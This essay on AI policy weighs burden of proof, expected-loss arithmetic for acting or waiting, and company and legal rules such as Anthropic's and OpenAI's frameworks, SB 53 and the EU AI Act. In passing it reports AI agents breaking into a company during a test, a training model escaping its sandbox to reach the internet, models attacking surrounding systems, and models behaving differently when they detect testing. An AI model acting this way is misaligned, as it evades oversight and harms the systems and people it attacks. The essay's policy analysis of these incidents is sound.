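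Suppose AI agents can now do tasks that take a person 10 hours, and the figure has been doubling every year. Without new rules, people expect it to quadruple next year, to 40 hours. A policy of the kind Ball describes might allow 30. Keeping today's rate of growth would mean 20, and keeping today's capabilities would mean 10. Either 40, 20 or 10 could be called the status quo, so the rule that "whoever wants a change must justify it" puts the burden on different people depending on which one we choose.

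Changing a policy often has costs, such as retraining staff or rewriting contracts, and a comparison of policies should include them. Apart from those costs, an appeal to the status quo does little more than restate the speaker's preference.

### Liberty and the duty to explain

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have developed the argument from liberty in the most detail. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A tipster doesn't have to justify his odds on the Kentucky Derby, because people can ignore them. But citizens can't ignore government restrictions on AI. If a government imposes them because it thinks extinction has a 10% chance, it has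 to explain how that estimate was reached, and the forecaster who supplied the estimate has to provide the explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to generalise from similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past is much like extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Scientists can do this fairly well for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

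The forecaster must then rely on their own judgement, and judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, but a quarter of them gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The forecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

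A good track record wouldn't settle whom to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overestimate a one-in-a-million chance ten thousandfold. Yet such events affect her average score so little that detecting her error would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

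Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that depend on these forecasts, such as restricting AI development, and choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In a footnote, they explicitly put the burden of proof on people who call for restrictions, who must justify their estimates and answer the suspicion that those estimates are too high. They don't examine why the estimates might be too low, since nobody is using low estimates to restrict anyone.

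*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, extends the argument to the rest of the calculation. It argues that nobody knows how large the effects of a restriction would be, or even whether it would make a catastrophe more or less likely. It also questions whether anyone can quantify the harm of violating a principle of legitimate government. The essay reports that many scholars who opposed a 2024 California AI safety bill did so mainly because they thought the government was overstepping its authority.

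A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't apply to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They think a government needs a stronger justification when the harms it wants to prevent haven't happened yet, when the people it restricts wouldn't be the ones causing them, and when it bypasses normal procedures, for example by executive order. By this standard, voluntary testing before release needs fairly little justification, while requiring approval for each new model would need much more.

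Narayanan and Kapoor support the higher bar with the history of encryption. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it to communicate in secret. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually ended those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good example of a precaution that would have done far more harm than officials realised. They also mention dynamite, which terrorists used so widely that Americans came to accept more government surveillance. They think these cases show that governments shouldn't restrict new technology automatically, which is a weaker claim than saying governments shouldn't restrict AI.

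### A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat a guess that the risk is 10% as a measurement. But a guess of 0.01% is no easier to justify. A government should be able to explain its policy both to the companies it restricts and to the people whose lives it lets companies risk, and it can't justify the policy to either group by saying that the forecasts are unreliable.

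A government can also justify some restrictions without giving any probability of extinction. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company during a test. Citizens can check both facts. A government could cite them to justify requiring outside tests that delay each release by a month, and someone who thinks the extinction story is nonsense could still accept the requirement.

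Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state acts against a company when it restricts it, but only fails to prevent a risk when it permits one. Many people accept that this difference matters. But one of a state's main purposes is to protect people from each other, so the difference can at most raise the standard for restrictions, not excuse the state from weighing what happens without them.

Their test for good policies also seems too strict. It rejects any precaution whose only benefit is averting a catastrophe, because that precaution wouldn't help if the risk were negligible. It does so even if the risk is actually large. Fire insurance would fail for the same reason. (People buy insurance for themselves, whereas a restriction imposes burdens on others, but that is again a reason to ask for more evidence, not to exclude the policy.) One reader commented under the 2024 essay that policies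 should also be helpful if the risk is high, and asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, given what they say about forecasts. They do have arguments for this. For example, they think restrictions would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and distract governments from better defences. But citizens can reasonably reject those arguments too.

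The reply works best for measures that impose little burden, and Narayanan and Kapoor already support many of these, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. It works less well for a ban on open-weight models, which would take a useful tool from many people for an uncertain benefit. The main disagreement is about measures between these two, such as licensing.

### What waiting is worth

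Even someone who accepts that a government may act has to decide whether it should act yet. Suppose an official's credence in a danger is 5%, and the danger would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A measure that costs 10 units would avert half of that loss if she adopted it now. Her expected loss from acting now is the cost of the measure plus a 5% chance of losing the remaining 500 units:

10 + 0.05 × 500 = 35

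Suppose she could instead wait for research that will tell her for certain whether the danger is real. She would then pay for the measure only if she needed it. But it would work less well by then, because there would be less time to prepare. If it still averted 40% of the loss, her expected loss from waiting would be:

0.05 × (10 + 600) = 30.5

If it averted only 20%, her expected loss would be 0.05 × (10 + 800), or 40.5.

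| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never act | 50 |
| Act now | 35 |
| Wait for certain knowledge, then avert 40% if the danger is real | 30.5 |
| Wait for certain knowledge, then avert 20% if the danger is real | 40.5 |

Waiting saves the official the cost of an unnecessary measure, but makes the measure weaker if she turns out to need it. If e is the share of the loss that the measure averts now and e′ is the share it would avert later, then waiting for certain knowledge is better when:

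(1 − p)c > pL(e − e′)

With these numbers, the left side is 9.5, and waiting is better if the later measure would avert more than 31% of the loss. If the official's credence in the danger were 20% instead of 5%, the later measure would have to avert more than 46%, so waiting would be better only if the delay reduced the measure's effectiveness very little.

Research rarely brings certainty. Suppose it would reveal a real danger only 70% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where there was no danger. Even if the later measure averted 40% of the loss, her expected loss from waiting would rise from 30.5 to about 36.8, which is more than her expected loss from acting now. With that rate of false alarms, the research would have to detect a real danger about 80% of the time to make waiting worthwhile. If she learned nothing from it, her best option after waiting would be to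 adopt the weaker measure anyway, with an expected loss of 40.

The calculation so far assumes that she incurs the measure's full cost of 10 units as soon as she adopts it. Suppose instead that she could adopt it now and drop it after the research, at a cost of only 5 units. With perfect research, her expected loss would then be 0.05 × 510 + 0.95 × 5, or about 30.3, which is slightly better than waiting even when the later measure would avert 40%. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when a law would be hard to repeal than when it has an expiry date.

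### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks takes a long time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people vulnerable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the idea from the previous year's edition of the same international assessment. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend specific policies, so they leave governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

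That depends on how much less effective later action would be. The earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capabilities might make mitigation impossible. In the example, e′ would then be zero and the expected loss from waiting would be 50, even if the official learned the exact truth. But she might learn how to design a better measure. If a later measure averted 60% of the loss instead of 50%, and she learned for certain whether she needed it, waiting would reduce her expected loss to 20.5. People who fear ineffective laws probably have something like this in mind.

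Narayanan has argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses agents that drive cars or book travel. Such agents have to fail in real conditions before they can improve, and people may not want to be the ones they practise on. If dangerous systems also have to develop this slowly, there should be warnings while action can still help. But Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The July attack didn't depend on adoption either, since the agents broke in during a test.

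The quality of future evidence matters as much as its timing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. They also warn that failing to identify risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources. If tests are becoming less likely to detect a danger, waiting for more test results is less useful than it seems.

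Whether waiting is reasonable can therefore differ between dangers. Evidence about AI's role in cyberattacks is already fairly strong, so officials would gain little by waiting to learn whether the problem exists. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, which would leave some time to learn more. But they used evidence published before December 2025, so they couldn't consider the incidents of 2026.

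### Laws that produce evidence

Governments can adopt some AI regulations while postponing others. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

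They propose 15 such measures. For instance, developers would have to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents, and let independent experts assess risks. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues expect the downsides to be slight. If a rule covers every system that costs more than a certain amount to develop, the developers of some harmless systems will have to do unnecessary paperwork.

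Suppose that, in the example where research detects a danger 70% of the time, a reporting duty would cost 1 unit and raise that rate to 95%. If the official imposed the duty and waited, her expected loss would be about 33, compared with 36.8 for waiting without it and 35 for adopting the full measure now. This is a good argument for Casper and colleagues' approach, provided the reports reveal that much. An independent risk assessment can cost far more than filling in a form, so each of the 15 measures needs its own estimate.

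Casper and colleagues think calls for more evidence often serve to delay regulation, and they quote defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels who sound a lot like opponents of AI laws. The resemblance proves less than it seems to, because they chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Presumably people said similar things about dangers that turned out to be imaginary, and they were right. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". But if tobacco companies had needed to prove that cigarettes were safe before selling them, the demand would have delayed sales instead of regulation.

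*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues object that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't show that the standard is wrong. A more serious problem is that the standard depends only on how much a policy commits the government to, although the action threshold also depends on how much harm the policy would avert.

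The two groups have since moved closer, or perhaps were never far apart. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should help produce evidence as well as use it. They want officials to look for ways to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a category of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise support "evidence-seeking policies", and think officials should consider how any AI policy would affect what researchers can learn. For example, open-weight models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while closed models make it easier for companies to monitor what users do.

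Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to help scientists reach a consensus, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. A consensus would be very useful, but it shouldn't be a condition for acting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no consensus on AI risks, because evidence is unlikely to reconcile the two camps' worldviews. A government that waited for agreement might therefore never act.

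Evidence is worth collecting only if someone can use it in time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes a plan from Anthropic's chief executive on this ground. He wanted transparency laws first and stricter rules once there was more evidence. He also estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away, but California took until September 2025, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT, to pass a fairly light transparency law. If the stricter rules took another three years, the official in the example might learn that the danger was real and still be unable to avert any of the loss. A government that plans to wait for evidence should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the evidence shows danger.

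### Do experts separate the two questions?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament measured how probable experts thought extinction was, but not which precautions they would support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 AI company employees signed a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement shows support for a precaution, but as with the open letters that Yampolskiy cites, readers can't tell from a signature how probable the signatory thinks a catastrophe is. The signatories also chose to sign, so they aren't a representative sample of AI researchers.

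Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has given a reason for slowing down that doesn't depend on a probability estimate. In a post quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes labs will slow down voluntarily until they have common safety standards.

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this bewildered experts, since the figure was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. Khan's remark shows that we can infer little about someone's attitude to the risk from the probability they give, and even less about the policies they would support.

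A survey could test this by asking the same people how likely they think a specific catastrophe is and whether they would support a specific measure at a stated cost. It could then ask whether they would support the measure if the catastrophe were half as likely, or if the measure were twice as expensive. People who keep the two questions separate should be able to change their answer about the policy when the cost changes without changing their estimate of the danger.

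## Company and legal rules that act before danger is proved

In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that company policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for any model that reached a capability threshold of this kind. The policy also required them if Anthropic hadn't yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold.

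Anthropic had the burden of showing that a new model was well below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. If it didn't have enough evidence to say so, the default was to add them. Anthropic had met this burden for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and Anthropic reported that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It didn't have to believe that the model was dangerous to add the safeguards, and it said it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

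Anthropic seems to have meant that its tests no longer gave it good grounds for dismissing the danger. Taken literally, "rule out" would require every safeguard on every model, because nobody can rule anything out completely. Anthropic's rule is reasonable only if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm, and it mostly was. Classifiers screened conversations for a narrow class of weapons information, which took a moderate amount of extra computing and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. If such safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and avert half of a loss of 1,000 units, their action threshold is 0.2%. A company can put the probability of that loss above 0.2% and still think the model is probably harmless.

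The rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a different threshold, the one for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. That was a sensible response to an uncertain finding, but an easy one, because a report costs far less than holding a model back.

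### Astra in August and in September

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. The company's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with Critical capability must also have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

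OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It was still testing Astra and had not found that it was Critical, but it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until there was more evidence that its models behaved as intended. These pauses were also a response to the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to doubt about Astra.

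The same post sets a burden of proof for dismissing alerts. If OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This strict standard makes sense because pausing one run unnecessarily does little harm compared with another break-in.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had enough evidence by 1 September for a positive finding, and that it concluded Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known flaws. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser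 and, starting from an ordinary user account, took full control of a well-protected operating system.

Despite this finding, OpenAI judged in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. This is consistent because the question had changed. In August, OpenAI was asking whether Astra could carry out such attacks, but now it was asking whether Astra would do so despite the safeguards, either for a criminal or on its own initiative.

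The published evidence on that question is weaker. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent tries will get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers and monitoring back up the refusals, so Astra may be much better protected than this suggests. But the case for releasing it then depends heavily on the classifiers and monitoring.

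OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task, as the agents had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. The number of tests affects how reassuring Astra's result is. Even after 100 tests without an attempt, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

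### Safety cases for training

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start, so a critic doesn't first have to produce even the scintilla of evidence of danger that Walton would ask for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries such as aerospace and nuclear power have historically used safety cases.

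On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Developers would then bear the burden of proof much earlier than under a rule about releases. The earlier timing matters because the agents in the July attack did their damage during a test.

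Suppose a team claims that continuing its training run won't cause serious harm outside the company. It might argue that the model can't reach the internet from its sandbox (the isolated environment where it trains), and that monitors would stop it in time if it did. To support the first claim, the team could report how partly trained versions of the model fared when told to attack the sandbox. To support the second, it could report how many staged escapes the monitors missed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists both attacks on the sandbox and live monitoring among OpenAI's recommendations.

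Setting out the argument like this lets a reviewer say exactly where it fails. On 20 September, a model in training used a badly configured network service to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A safety case for that run would have lost its first supporting claim and depended entirely on the monitors.

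The standard of proof in OpenAI's proposal is vague. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, so for now it would require the documentation but not a demonstration of safety. The proposal is clearer about what happens when a reviewer is unconvinced. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, so the team would have to satisfy them all.

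The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. It also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

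### When a pause depends on competitors

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as requiring certainty that the AI would be safe, which is a much stricter standard than adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment.

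Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy adds that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five companies each create an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 7.8%. If the pause makes the other four more reckless, so that each creates a 2.6% risk, the total rises to about 10%. If their risk rises only to 2.2% each, the total is about 8.5%, which is still lower than it was before the pause. Anthropic's argument therefore needs evidence about how its rivals would react. All five companies could also make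 this argument at once, each pointing to the other four, although the risk would be zero if they all paused.

The new policy mainly commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it must match their safety or delay until it can.

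Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic had to add safeguards if it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous. Some parts of the policy still favour caution when Anthropic is uncertain about a model. But under the rules about competitors, which Anthropic placed in an appendix, it has no obligation to delay if it can't tell how advanced or how careful its rivals are. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information.

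The revision removed a promise that outsiders could hold Anthropic to, but the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and has clarified the policy to say so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

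OpenAI has said that it will slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. That statement has no exception for competitors, but since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two companies therefore differ less than that statement alone suggests.

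### Companies that judge their own cases

A weakness of all these company rules is that the developer who has to show that a model is safe also decides whether it has done so. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the company's own managers would review its safety cases. These people also decide what standards such as "sufficiently minimize" or "a strong argument" mean.

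Giving several managers a veto helps less than it seems to. If three managers each independently catch a bad safety case 60% of the time, only 6.4% of bad cases get past all of them. But if they all rely on the same faulty test, or all want the model released by the same date, close to 40% could get through.

A company can also change the standard shortly before applying it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company relaxed a requirement because it was unnecessary or because it was hard to meet.

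In their defence, the companies know more about their models than anyone else, and they have sometimes acted against their commercial interests. OpenAI's 11-day halt and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra show that its standard rules some things out, but not whether the standard is strict enough.

Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. But it requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when a trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its own risk is small compared with its rivals', its board and the trust must also approve.

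### California's two bills

GovAI says that voluntary company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law can leave the final judgement with the company or transfer it to someone outside.

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have come closest to a legal duty to make AI safe before release. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and they couldn't have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. An early version required "reasonable assurance" that a model didn't pose such a risk. Legislators later weakened this to "reasonable care", which concerns how a developer behaves rather than what it can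 prove. The bill didn't require anyone's approval before release, so if the state later sued a developer, it would have had to prove that the developer broke the law.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models because of their size and expense, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He did not reject the idea of acting on unproved dangers, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

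A year later, he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and it sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require any official to find that a model is safe before its developer releases it.

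SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. But the company still writes the promises, can revise them if it publishes its reasons, and can keep more demanding ones in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* goes beyond what these laws require. TensorFeed, a news aggregator, describes the first document as the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's safety policy. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

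### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places the burden of proof on different parties at different stages. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but if those arguments fail, the model keeps the classification. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if nobody has shown that this particular model is dangerous.

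The European Commission has more to prove if it wants to intervene further. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern", it can request measures to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, for which the Act requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission will presumably want at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a milder measure, since it would be odd to need less. Under the Act, it can enforce these rules from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

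This arrangement partly solves the problem of self-assessment, because the Commission can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's results. But the Commission can't block every new model until it is satisfied. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further, because under it developers should proceed only if they find the remaining risks acceptable. However, the developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable, so the code has the same problem as the company policies.

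### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, proposed a much stricter default in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

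The Statement requires both proof of safety and public support before the prohibition could be lifted. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligent system would be controllable, the public could still reject it, for instance because they didn't want machines to make most important decisions. The Statement doesn't say who would judge whether either condition had been met. A prohibition would need a body to do this, and whoever ran it would have enormous power over the technology.

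A common objection to the prohibition is that scientists can't reach a consensus about a system that nobody may build. The objection has some force, because tests on weaker systems may not show how a far more capable one would behave. Supporters can reply that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems and from theory, and that if the only way to find out whether something might kill everyone is to build it, that is not a good reason to build it. I think this reply works against someone who wants to build superintelligence immediately, but the prohibition might still never end.

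The required consensus also gives a minority of scientists something like a veto. Experts disagree widely about AI risk, and there is no consensus that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be catastrophic. Under the Statement, this disagreement keeps the prohibition in place. If a government required a consensus on danger before acting, the same disagreement would leave companies free to continue.

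Opponents can also object that the prohibition would delay any cures and wealth that only superintelligence could bring, and that a country that obeyed it might fall behind one that didn't. These objections are serious, but weaker than they would be against a halt to all AI development, since the Statement would leave companies free to build less capable systems. As those systems approached the limit, though, somebody would have to decide where superintelligence began.

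OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested a more gradual version in a post, with industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (reported in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Scientists would have to agree only about the next step, rather than about superintelligence in advance.

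The steps are hard to measure. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores. The proposal sets a burden of proof and a default, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits, so for now it has no independent judge.

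### The US administration's case against restrictions

The Trump administration puts the burden on those who want to restrict AI. In January 2025, the president ordered officials to remove policies that hindered American leadership in AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". An executive order in December 2025 said that 50 different sets of state rules would be hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it called for a national policy that would burden companies as little as possible.

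The Action Plan's case against slowing American companies is practical and doesn't depend on AI being safe. The plan says that the most powerful systems may create new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and weapons, and recommends that the government evaluate them. But it also argues that the United States is in a race whose winner will gain great economic and military advantages, so slowing American companies would be dangerous too.

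If the administration is right about the race, a restriction that slows American companies needs strong support. Differences between state laws are a reason to have one national law, but that law could be strict or lenient. Concern about the race, like Andreessen's similar worry about China, is a much stronger objection to a unilateral ban on training than to SB 53's duty to report serious incidents. To oppose that duty too, the administration would have to show that even light rules do more harm than the information is worth.

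### Safety, danger or disclosure

The table sorts the rules by what someone must show. The EU's AI Act appears under two headings because it puts the burden of proof on the developer at first and on the Commission later.

| Rule | What somebody must show | Who must show it, and how strongly | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof of safety** | | | |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 rule, 2025 | The model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic, to its own satisfaction | It adds safeguards |
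| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | OpenAI, to its own satisfaction | Development or release waits |
| OpenAI's proposal for training | The run is safe enough to continue | The developer, to every senior reviewer's satisfaction | The run stops |
| Anthropic's policy on highly capable models, 2026 | Catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic, by a strong argument | It must delay if it clearly leads, but often needn't otherwise |
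| EU classification of large models | The model carries no systemic risk | The developer, by substantiated arguments | Extra duties apply |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development will be safe and the public wants it | Nobody named; broad consensus and strong buy-in | The prohibition continues |
| **Proof of danger or wrongdoing** | | | |
| EU request for measures to reduce risk | The model may pose a systemic risk | The Commission, by a serious and substantiated concern | The developer's own measures stand |
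| SB 1047 in court (vetoed) | The developer broke its duties | The state, on the balance of probabilities | The developer isn't liable |
| **Disclosure only** | | | |
| SB 53's reporting duties | What the developer did and found | The developer, truthfully | It can be fined |

These differences matter most when a model's test results are ambiguous. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under a rule like Anthropic's in 2025, it would add safeguards and could then release the model. Under SB 53, it could release the model after publishing its assessment, as long as it followed its own framework. In the EU, it would have to reduce the risk first, but the Commission would need its own evidence to demand further measures. The Statement on Superintelligence wouldn't apply, because a model could help someone make such a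 weapon without being better than people at nearly everything.
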